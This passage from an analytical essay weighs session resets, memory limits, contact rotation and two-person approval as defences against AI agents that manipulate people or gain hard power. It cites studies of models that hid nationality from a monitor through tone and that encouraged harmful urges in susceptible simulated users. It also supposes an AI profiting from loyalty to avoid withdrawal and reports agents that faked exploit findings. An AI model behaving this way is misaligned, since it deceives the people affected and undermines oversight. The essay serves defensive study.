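Attached users can also resist the end of a relationship. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and some described the loss of a friend or partner. Within about a day, the company promised to restore the model for paying subscribers. It removed the model again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice and despite further protests. OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that would be hundreds of thousands of people.

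Those users had kept their saved memories and past chats when the model changed in August, so lost memory can't explain their distress. The new model's manner is a more likely cause, and this fits the trial results. Some protesters preferred GPT-4o for their work, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep subscribers happy, so attachment was only part of the pressure.

Still, a company reversed its decision to withdraw an AI system, GPT-4o, partly because people were fond of it. The reversal can be explained without supposing that GPT-4o wanted it or did anything to bring it about. A system that did want to stay in use could benefit from the same loyalty without asking anyone for help. Staff who had worked with it every day might be the people best placed to press for its return, and a company would find it harder to overrule them than to ignore strangers online.

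## Does rotating an agent's human contacts make manipulation harder?

A company can rotate an agent among different people so that no one grows too close to it. This could make manipulation harder in two ways. During training, rotation can remove the reward for investing effort in one person, so the model never learns to do it. After deployment, rotation can interrupt the agent's growing influence over someone. But it also gives the agent contact with more people, some of whom may be easy to persuade.

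### Removing the reward for changing people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses systems such as news recommenders. A recommender that has to predict which articles people will click on can do better by learning what readers like, or by changing its readership, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper proposes a training method called context swapping to remove the reward for changing the readership.

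The method trains $N$ learners on $N$ copies of an environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up some of its score to change its copy, the later benefit goes to the next learner in that copy.

The researchers tested the method in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that each learner plays against its own past self. On every turn $t$ the learner makes a move $a_t$, either "cooperate" or "defect", and scores

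$$r_t = [a_{t-1}=\text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[a_t=\text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each pair of square brackets counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Defecting gains half a point now and costs a full point next turn. A learner that always defects therefore averages −½ a turn, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

Cooperating is the unwanted behaviour here. It represents investing in someone, because the learner accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later. The researchers trained the learners only on the current turn's score, so a learner that worked as intended would defect.

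Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. Unwanted cooperation spread when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have better scores at each comparison, which made them more likely to be copied.

To see how swapping counters this, suppose there are ten learners and only one cooperates. Without swapping, the cooperator scores 0 a turn and the other nine score −½, so the selection step copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator improves an environment for its successor and moves into one that a defector has just left, so it scores −1, its successor scores +½, and the other eight still score −½. The total is −4.5 either way, but the cooperator now has the lowest score instead of the highest, so the selection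 step removes it.

In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except with small populations and very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every turn, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in similar ones and changed how often they visited. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed the readers faster, and swapping did not noticeably slow this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the copies became so different that the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. This is discouraging for real use, where people differ from the start.

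Swapping also works only if the learner that collects the benefit is a competitor. If all ten learners in the example cooperate, each inherits a good environment from another and they all score 0, with or without swapping. Much the same is true of copies of a single chatbot. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version that more people come back to. Rotating users among copies of the same version would still reward that version for cultivating them. To remove that reward, the company would have to rotate users between the two versions, but then it could hardly tell which version had brought them back.

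Companies may not want to give up that information. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest trained and deployed recommenders using rewards for long-term engagement, which improved retention in live tests. For chatbots, *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) proposes training a model against a simulated user to explore the user's traits and keep long conversations going.

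### What short-sighted training can miss

Context swapping deliberately makes training short-sighted, which can encourage quick manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of clickbait: a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system trained only on today's click will choose the headline, whereas one trained over a longer period can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer training horizons partly for this reason. Rotation during training could therefore remove the reward for slow manipulation while also hiding the later losses from quick manipulation.

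Short-sighted systems can still shift people's preferences. In simulations from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did the same less strongly.

An alternative is to account for long-term effects in training and penalise the harmful ones. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends this for language models, noting that current reinforcement learning uses only people's immediate preferences. If that is right, context swapping has little to remove from such training now, but would matter more if companies started rewarding models for long relationships. But a long-term measure is safe only if it captures the harm. If it mostly measures whether people come back, it rewards the behaviour that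 swapping is supposed to discourage.

### The nearest test on language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of context swapping on language models. The closest work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA rewards it only for its immediate result, plus an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. Like context swapping, MONA stops a model from earning reward by setting up a gain that arrives in a later step.

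In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

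The researchers then had a separate, frozen model make the loan decision and gave the model being trained credit for the result, and the hidden signals returned. Using a different model for the second step made no difference as long as the first model earned credit for the outcome. Similarly, a company that rotates its agents every week but scores each of them on whether the customer renews at the end of the year could recreate the same incentive.

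MONA can't stop manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering someone for a good rating. It may also reduce performance, because a model can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a toy task in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking the camera that watches it. With a learned overseer, the best-calibrated agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

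### Models that pick out susceptible people

Single-step manipulation can also be selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

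The model learned to encourage the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by clues in their background information, even when the text did not describe the 2% as gullible. The model did no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests contained nothing to set off the behaviour.

All the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that a model can learn to target people without a long relationship. Each conversation was a single exchange and the reward came immediately, so moving the model to a new person afterwards would have changed nothing.

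Hiding information about the people who give feedback from the model might help more. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its replies. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. That protection weakens when the raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

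### Officials and bribes

Governments rotate officials for much the same reason that a company might rotate an agent's contacts. A bribe relies on trust, since neither side can enforce the deal in court, and trust grows more easily between people who expect to meet again.

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this in Bonn after the German federal government decided to rotate staff in sensitive posts. In each of 30 rounds, one student played a firm and another an official. The firm could offer a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the official received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

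A selfish official would take a bribe and still decide honestly, so a selfish firm would never offer one. A lasting relationship can change that, because an official who returns the favour may get another in the next round.

The experiment compared 54 students, whom a computer re-matched at random every round, with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier study of the same game. With re-matching, the average bribe fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to return the favour.

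Rotating officials can reduce bribery even if firms keep offering bribes. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021), in *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. With rotation, firms offered bribes as often as before, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer damaging decisions. How often to rotate remains unclear. A Czech experiment, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool*, found that the number of rounds between rotations made no difference.

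These results apply best to an agent that needs a continuing accomplice, someone who helps now because they expect something in return later. They apply much less to an agent that convinces an administrator that a dangerous request is harmless, because that administrator isn't helping in exchange for a future reward.

Anonymity is another difference. The students in Bonn repeatedly met the same three partners, but they didn't know this and couldn't tell them apart, so the effect can't have come simply from meeting new people. An agent at work normally sees each person's name and can resume earlier dealings if that person returns. Even when students were rematched every round, 14.3% of decisions were corrupt, which fits Abbink's warning that bribery also happens in one-off encounters.

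### Auditors and lost expertise

Auditing offers evidence from real workplaces, because an auditor checks a client's accounts much as a person might supervise an agent's work, and may become too trusting after years with the same client. Lennox explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate at least every five years. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey describe the debate over rotation as weighing the risk that an auditor who stays will lose their scepticism against the loss of client knowledge when an auditor leaves.

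The American evidence that rotating audit partners improves audits is weak. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, studied a large sample of public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audits took more hours after a rotation. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* also found no material improvement, and limited evidence that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later, particularly when the audit firm itself was fairly new to the client.

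A more favourable study covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010 and found that compulsory rotation raised audit quality, according to Singapore Management University. So the benefit probably depends on the setting, and a company can't assume that a new supervisor will be a better one.

The loss of expertise could be worse with agents than with auditors. An auditor who takes over a client has professional training and colleagues to ask. Someone who takes over an unfamiliar agent halfway through a database migration may not know what normal behaviour looks like, so a strange request might not stand out. But audit clients rarely try to win over their auditors as skilfully as AI models have persuaded people in experiments, so the audit studies may understate how much manipulation rotation could prevent.

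### One person or fifty?

Whether rotation reduces the risk depends on how quickly people give way. Suppose 2% of people would grant an agent dangerous access after one conversation, and the other 98% never would. An agent that has 50 conversations with one randomly chosen person has a 2% chance of success. If it talks to 50 different people, the chance that at least one of them gives way is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%$$

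Now suppose influence builds slowly, so that only 0.1% of people give in after one conversation, but 5% do within ten and 30% within fifty. The table compares the two cases. The percentages are invented because nobody has measured how many people would grant an AI dangerous access.

| When the person changes | People met | Chance of success if 2% give way at once and the rest never do | Chance of success if influence builds slowly |
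|---|---|---|---|
| After every conversation | 50 | 64% | 5% |
| After every ten conversations | 5 | 10% | 23% |
| Never | 1 | 2% | 30% |

Rotation cuts the risk from 30% to 5% if influence builds slowly, and raises it from 2% to 64% if one talk is enough for some people. More generally, if a share $q_m$ of people give way within $m$ conversations, rotating after every $m$ of a total of $M$ gives the agent a chance of

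$$1-(1-q_m)^{M/m}$$

If 30% of people give way over fifty conversations, rotating contacts after each conversation lowers the risk only if fewer than about 0.7% of people give way in a single one. That is hard to achieve in a company with many employees, because some of them will be tired, new or in a hurry.

A third possibility is that nobody is especially susceptible and every conversation carries the same 2% chance of success, perhaps because success depends on how busy the person is that day. Then the agent succeeds 64% of the time with or without rotation.

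Rotation creates more witnesses, an advantage the table leaves out. If the agent tries to manipulate everyone it meets, and each person who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it, its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it falls from 64% to about 17%. But this advantage depends on the agent approaching people who will refuse. An agent that could recognise susceptible people, as the model in the therapy experiment learned to do, could behave perfectly with everyone else and leave them nothing to report. If it recognised them without error, its chance of success would return to 64%.

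### Requiring two approvals

A company can reduce the danger of a single susceptible person by requiring two people to approve an important action. If each has a 2% chance of giving way and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Fifty people make 25 separate pairs, and the chance that the agent wins over at least one whole pair is

$$1-(1-0.0004)^{25} \approx 1\%$$

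This is far below the 64% chance with 50 single approvers. Requiring two approvals also helps if influence builds slowly. If each person in a fixed pair has a 30% chance of giving way over time, the agent's chance of success falls from 30% with one approver to 9% with both.

The company has to choose the pairs, though. If the agent can collect approvals from any two of the 50 people, it needs only two of them to be susceptible, and the chance of that is about 26%. An agent refused by the second approver shouldn't be able to take the same request to a third.

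Independence is also hard to achieve. A second approver who sees that a trusted colleague has already signed may barely read the request. If the second person agrees half the time once the first has given way, the chance that both give way rises from 0.04% to 1% per pair, and the chance that this happens in at least one of 25 pairs reaches 22%. The approvers should therefore decide without seeing each other's answers. Preferably, they should also check the request against the company's own records as well as the agent's explanation, since one persuasive message could otherwise convince them both.

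Requiring two approvals protects only actions that the software blocks until both are given. An agent that steals an administrator's password can bypass the approvals unless the system still requires a second person's consent when someone logs in with that password.

### Profiles and handover notes

Rotation interrupts influence only if neither what the agent has learned about people nor what they have come to believe about the agent carries over to later assignments. Suppose ten people, including Maria, the finance manager, take weekly turns supervising an agent on a company's billing migration. If the agent keeps a note that Maria responds well to arguments about cost, it can use the note again when she returns nine weeks later. If the company also rotates agents but lets them share user profiles, each new agent starts with everything earlier agents learned about Maria.

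Handover notes between people can carry influence too. Maria might tell her successor that the agent is reliable and its deletion requests are usually fine. The successor then starts with Maria's trust in the agent, however the agent earned it. Audit firms face a similar difficulty. Gipper and colleagues found evidence that these firms use "shadowing" to prepare for a change of lead partner, which presumably lets the successor learn about the client in advance. Shadowing preserves expertise, but it could also pass on the outgoing partner's blind spots.

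Banning handovers wouldn't solve this, because the new supervisor would then have to ask somebody how the migration works, most obviously the agent, which has been there longest. If people rotate while the agent keeps its memory, the agent gradually accumulates more information about the job than any supervisor has, and each newcomer depends more on its account. The outgoing supervisor should instead write the handover, limit it to checkable facts, such as which records have moved and which backups someone has tested, and leave out any judgment about whether the agent can be trusted. The operator should also withhold the agent's notes about the previous supervisor.

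## How much usefulness is lost, and which limits are worth the cost?

How much usefulness an agent loses from limits on continuity depends mostly on its job. Coding agents that forget earlier sessions do nearly as well as those that remember them. A personal assistant that forgets its user loses much more usefulness, although a short record kept outside the agent could restore a good part of it.

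### What agents lose without memory

The measured losses from removing memory in coding are small, although the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that agents that forget a project's conventions repeat old mistakes. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on tasks from real software projects after it had worked through earlier ones. On 133 hard tasks, the agent solved 35.3% without memory and 42.6% with the best of five memory systems. On 50 tasks that it could usually solve anyway, it solved 94.0% without memory and slightly fewer when its memory included unrelated work.

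*VibeMemBench* (2026) favored memory by keeping only the 111 tasks on which a remembered experience had already helped one model. When five other models were given the same experiences, four solved 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points more tasks than without memory, though chance could explain each gain. The fifth did no better. The paper also tested four existing memory systems, which had to search the projects' history for useful experiences. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the agent did no better than without memory.

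Memory seems to save work. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found that memory cut an agent's cost per bug-fixing task by 17%, while its success rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.6%, which is not a statistically significant difference. In the *MemDev-Bench* tests, agents that could read the full records of their earlier tasks took about 34% fewer steps. Limiting memory may therefore slow a software company's work more than it lowers the quality. The Amazon team also found that the same memory helped models of middling ability and held back the strongest ones, so the loss from limiting it may shrink as models improve.

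Those experiments used separate tasks, and an agent loses more if it forgets halfway through a job. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) tested agents on chains of tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and maths, where later steps depended on earlier sessions. Agents succeeded 10.6% of the time without memory and 18.3% with the researchers' own memory system, and the gap grew with the length of the chain. Memory also helps with repeated attempts. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), one phone-operating agent with long-term memory went from 50.0% to 78.6% success on single-app tasks over three attempts. Some of that gain came from having more tries, but most agents without such memory stopped improving after the first. A reset would also stop an agent from learning through repeated attempts to get round its restrictions, so in this case the lost usefulness can't be separated from the safety benefit.

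In customer support, much of the benefit comes from a good customer record, which any agent could use. *Memory Bear AI* (2025) describes a commercial product that shows the same customer history to whichever person or AI takes the call. Customers reportedly repeated their details 92% less often, and calls became 40% shorter. These figures are weak evidence because they come from the vendor, but the design makes sense because callers can stop repeating themselves even if they never reach the same agent twice.

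In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a second model watch an agent at work and remind it of requirements it was about to overlook. Success on simulated customer service rose from 55.0% to 61.8%, though a stronger agent gained only 2.5 points. An operator who resets the agent between customers would keep all of this benefit, because it depends only on memory within a single support case.

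The best evidence on tutoring comes from a five-month Python course in Taipei. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave 770 high-school students the same chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order. For the other half, the platform chose each problem using a running estimate of the student's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The history that helped them was this narrow estimate, held by the platform.

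Other tutoring studies provide less evidence about memory. *RegulaTutor* (2026) found that using a learner's history improved diagnosis, but tested this only in simulation. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but measured them immediately after tutoring. None of these studies tested with real students whether a tutor does better when it remembers them.

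Personal assistants would lose the most usefulness from limits on memory. In Chen and Paracha's tests, agents followed a preference the user had stated earlier 1.4% of the time without memory and 60.5% with it. That comparison is a little unfair, since an agent can hardly follow a preference it has never seen. Task completion is a better measure. It rose from 61% to 73% with memory on personal tasks that spanned several areas of a user's life.

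Memory helps less with how people want an assistant to behave. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences, such as wanting to approve messages before the assistant sent them, but never stated them as rules, so the assistant had to learn from their reactions. Without memory, it chose correctly 49.6% of the time, barely better than guessing (45.2%). The best memory system, a plain text file that the assistant read in full, raised this to 59.2%, while three systems that searched a larger store stayed at about 50%. When the researchers told the assistant which preference applied, it was right nearly every time. A short settings page might therefore help users more than months of remembered conversation, if they know what to write on it.

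### What forgetting improves

Some memories make an assistant worse, so removing them offsets part of the usefulness lost to a memory limit. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule or complained about work. The article also gives a hypothetical example of a runner who gets injured and keeps receiving meal plans for a marathon.

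Updating an agent's records doesn't always stop it from acting on outdated facts. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where an agent acts on an old fact even though the current one is in its context.

Agents also apply accurate memories in the wrong place. Li and colleagues studied preferences that differed between work and private life. The assistant with the text file got both settings right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory, because it often carried a preference from one setting into the other. Coding agents make a similar mistake. Among tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory, Chen, Liu and colleagues found 115 failures that a memory had visibly shaped. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program.

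Stored memories can also make a model too agreeable. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory systems than when the same models read the whole conversation. The systems tended to save a user's misconception and drop the correction that followed it. That result is as much a reason to keep fuller records as to limit memory. But *PersistBench* (2026) also found that models echoed the beliefs and claimed expertise in a stored profile when answering purely factual questions, which an agent with no profile can't do.

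Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, keeps memory off on his own AI accounts because it affects the answers and "we don't really know how much."

### The price of starting again

Developers have used session resets simply because they improved agents' work. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost coherence on long tasks and began wrapping up early as it neared its apparent context limit. Summarising the transcript didn't fix this, so they cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a structured handover. That worked, but it made the system more complicated, used more tokens and added some delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran each project as one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight". A company that wants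 resets for safety therefore can't rely on engineers to keep them once they stop improving the work.

The cost in time depends on how long a new agent needs before it can do useful work. Suppose a job takes $W$ hours, each session does $c$ hours of it, and every restart takes $r$ hours. The resets then add

$$r\left(\frac{W}{c}-1\right)$$

hours. The table uses an invented job of 30 hours.

| Work per session | Restarts | Time added if resuming takes half an hour | Time added if resuming takes six minutes |
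|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 | 1 hour (3%) | 0.2 hours (1%) |
| 5 hours | 5 | 2.5 hours (8%) | 0.5 hours (2%) |
| 1 hour | 29 | 14.5 hours (48%) | 2.9 hours (10%) |

A strict time cap wastes more time than this, because the time spent resuming also counts towards it. Under a one-hour cap with half-hour restarts, every session after the first has only half an hour for new work, so the job needs 58 restarts and takes 59 hours. With a half-hour cap, the job would never finish.

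Speeding up the restart helps about as much as lengthening the sessions. A longer handover might save time, but it would also leave more room for a hidden plan, so a short progress file in a fixed format is the better choice. The formula doesn't count mistakes caused by omissions in the handover. Anthropic points out that it is hard to know in advance which details later work will need, which is another reason to keep a full log.

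### Letting the operator hold the state

An operator can run a long project with short-lived agents by keeping the record of the work in its own software and giving each agent only what its task requires. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a large working example that searches the company's code for security flaws.

Cloudflare first had a model look for bugs in a single long session. After about an hour the context filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found, and a crash meant starting over. The engineers then moved the state into a database and treated the model as a "stateless compute engine". One group of agents maps a program, others look for specific kinds of flaw, and another tries to disprove each finding. They save their results labelled by run, program and stage, so a new agent can continue from them. Each agent's job uses less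 than a quarter of its context, and a crash loses only the task in progress.

The system has covered 128 code repositories, and its longest scan took just over 14 hours. About 12,000 of its 20,799 candidate flaws survived the first round of checks. A different model then assesses which flaws matter, and a person must approve every fix before it reaches Cloudflare's live systems. Cloudflare chose this design for reliability, not to stop agents from seeking power. That makes it good evidence that breaking up an agent's continuity can be compatible with long, valuable work, at least where the work divides into many separate investigations. The design also partly answers Ngo's worry about an all-knowing overseer, because ordinary code handles much of the coordination.

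But the agents write much of the state that the operator holds. One agent rewrites the instructions for later tasks. Hunting agents can start "sibling" agents and tell them where to look, and agents have added more than 25,000 requests to a shared wishlist of tools. A short-lived agent could use any of these channels to pass a plan to the next one. An operator worried about hidden plans would want the channels to use fixed formats or a person to read them. Cloudflare also can't trust the results without checking them, because its agents have edited source code to make their own exploits work and then reported the flaw they had created.

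Who decides what an agent gets back from stored state matters more than where that state is stored. *FAME* (2026) describes software that also keeps its state in an outside database but gives an agent back its own intermediate messages, which restores most of the continuity that a reset would remove.

Operators can manage access in the same way. Anthropic's managed agents run code in an environment that contains no passwords for outside services. The passwords stay in a vault, and a separate program uses them when Claude makes a permitted request. The agent never receives the passwords, so it can't copy them into its notes. It can still misuse a service during the session, so the operator also has to limit which requests the program passes on.

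### A test for no-regret defences

Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from persuasion and how much from hard power, but a simple test shows when that doesn't matter. Let $R$ be the total risk from a deployment and $s$ the share of it that comes from persuasion. A limit removes a fraction $p$ of the persuasion risk and a fraction $h$ of the hard-power risk, so its benefit is

$$R\,[\,sp+(1-s)h\,]$$

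Its cost $C$ has to be in the same units as $R$, for example expected losses in money. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the benefit moves in a straight line from $Rh$ to $Rp$, so its lowest value is at one of the two ends. The limit is therefore worth its cost for every possible $s$ only if

$$R\cdot\min(p,h) > C$$

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Let $R = 100$ and $C = 4$. A session reset with $p = 0.05$ and $h = 0.20$ is worth between 5 and 20, so it passes the test because even its minimum value exceeds $C$. Rotating an agent's contacts, with $p = 0.25$ and $h = 0$, is worth $25s$, which exceeds $C$ only if more than 16% of the risk comes from persuasion. Rotation therefore fails the test, even though its maximum value of 25 is higher than the reset's.

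We don't need to know $s$ to apply the test, but we still need to know $R$. With these fractions, the reset passes only if $R$ is above 80. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI agents are will still disagree about the reset, even if neither has any view on persuasion.

The fractions are uncertain too, and some could be negative. For example, $p$ is negative for rotation if a few people give way at once. A cautious operator should use the lowest plausible value of each fraction, which makes rotation look even worse.

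Two limits can pass together even if each fails alone. Suppose expiring credentials also cost 4, with $p = 0$ and $h = 0.30$. They fail alone because they achieve nothing if all the risk comes from persuasion. Combined with rotation at its invented value of $p = 0.25$, they cost 8 and are worth at least 25, assuming that the effects add up. An operator who later learned which route was the dangerous one would drop one of the two limits, but the pair would have been worth its cost either way.

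Lowering $C$ is often the easiest way to pass. If an agent loses almost no usefulness by forgetting, as seems to be true between separate coding tasks, even small reductions in both kinds of risk are enough.

### A coding agent, a tutor and an adviser

A coding agent with production access can change the live systems a company's customers use. The obvious danger is that it does harm directly through that access, but it could also talk an engineer into approving a bad change. Resetting the agent between tasks seems worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be small. In tests, this lowered the success rate by a few percentage points and added some steps, and the code and its version history preserve most of the project's state. The operator should combine the reset with a fresh work environment and credentials that expire. Resetting every hour is harder to justify because it could make the work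 take 50% longer unless restarts are very quick.

Requiring two people to approve changes to live systems is easier to justify than any reset, because it makes it harder for an agent to persuade an approver or to act without approval. Rotating the engineers is a poor choice here because it loses expertise.

A tutor that can only talk and set exercises has little access to misuse. If $R$ is 5 and a limit costs 4, even a limit that removed half the risk on both routes would be worth only 2.5. Frequent resets and rotation therefore fail for a tutor mainly because there is so little for them to prevent. What passes is nearly free. The platform can keep a narrow estimate of what the student knows, discard what the student said about family or friends, and end the arrangement when the course ends. In Taipei the estimate relied partly on students' conversations with the chatbot, but software can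 read a conversation for that purpose without keeping it for the tutor. (Children's privacy and attachment are separate reasons for limits, and this $R$ doesn't count them.)

A company that tutors millions of students has a larger $R$ because a bias in one model would reach all of them, and resets and rotation would do nothing to prevent that.

An adviser to government officials is the hardest of the three cases. If it can only write text, nearly all the risk comes from persuasion, so the operator only needs a defence that works when $s$ is close to 1. The test then reduces to $Rp > C$. Rotation might meet that test, but it would also do the most damage here if $p$ were negative, since one susceptible minister may be enough.

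It seems better to separate what the adviser knows about policy from what it knows about people. The adviser needs the history of a policy, which the department can keep in its own files under human editors. It has much less need of a profile of the official it advises, so withholding one would make it only slightly less useful. Such a profile would help an adviser that was trying to pressure the official, and the findings on sycophancy suggest that it would make even an honest adviser more inclined to agree with the official.

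Important advice should also go to a fresh session of a different model that hasn't seen the first model's conclusion. Anthropic's engineers found that agents praise their own work, and that it is much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of itself. These measures don't make a single briefing less persuasive, so the decision still needs two officials who check the sources independently.

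If the department then gives the adviser access to its email and files, hard power becomes a danger again, and the adviser also needs most of the coding agent's restrictions. Refusing that access may be the defence that sacrifices the least usefulness.

### False confidence and lost customers

Limits could make operators careless. Suppose monitoring removes half of a risk of 100, and a reset removes a fifth of the remaining 50, leaving 40. If operators trust the reset and monitor less carefully, so that monitoring removes only 30% of the risk, the remaining risk is $70 \times 0.8 = 56$, which is worse than the 50 left with no reset. In this invented example, the reset stops being worthwhile once monitoring removes less than 37.5% of the risk.

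This is a good argument against replacing monitoring with a limit, but a weak argument against having the limit. An operator can set the level of monitoring before introducing resets and not lower it afterwards. It can also have a test team try to carry a plan through a reset and record how often they succeed, so that staff don't have to rely on an impression of how well resets work. In the July 2026 evaluations, agents resumed their work within days of OpenAI wiping their notes, which is a reason not to assume that a wipe solves the problem.

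The commercial objection is stronger. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, compare an AI agent to a longtime executive assistant whom an employee would pay a good deal to take along to a new job. An agent that had read someone's letters and bank statements for decades might be even harder to give up. A company that made its assistant forget would lose that loyalty while its rivals kept it, and its users could leave easily because they can already transfer their memories to another provider.

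How much a company would lose depends on what it sells. Business customers may not notice that a coding agent's passwords are kept in a vault. Cloudflare adopted short-lived agents for its own benefit. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the code of popular coding agents and found that OpenHands, the second most popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, had no persistent memory, only project instructions written by people. A support company can keep each customer's record when it resets the agent.

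Lifelong personal assistants are different. Del Rosario still valued his chatbot when it remembered that his children needed car seats, and said that it "feels good to be seen". If only one company made its assistant forget, it would probably lose some of these users. It could choose a milder limit, such as the rolling expiry dates that Frazier and Joseph discuss, though these might delete something the user later needs. Any stricter limit would have to apply to its competitors too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, has drafted a law that would do this for teenagers by requiring companies to wipe a chatbot's memory between sessions.
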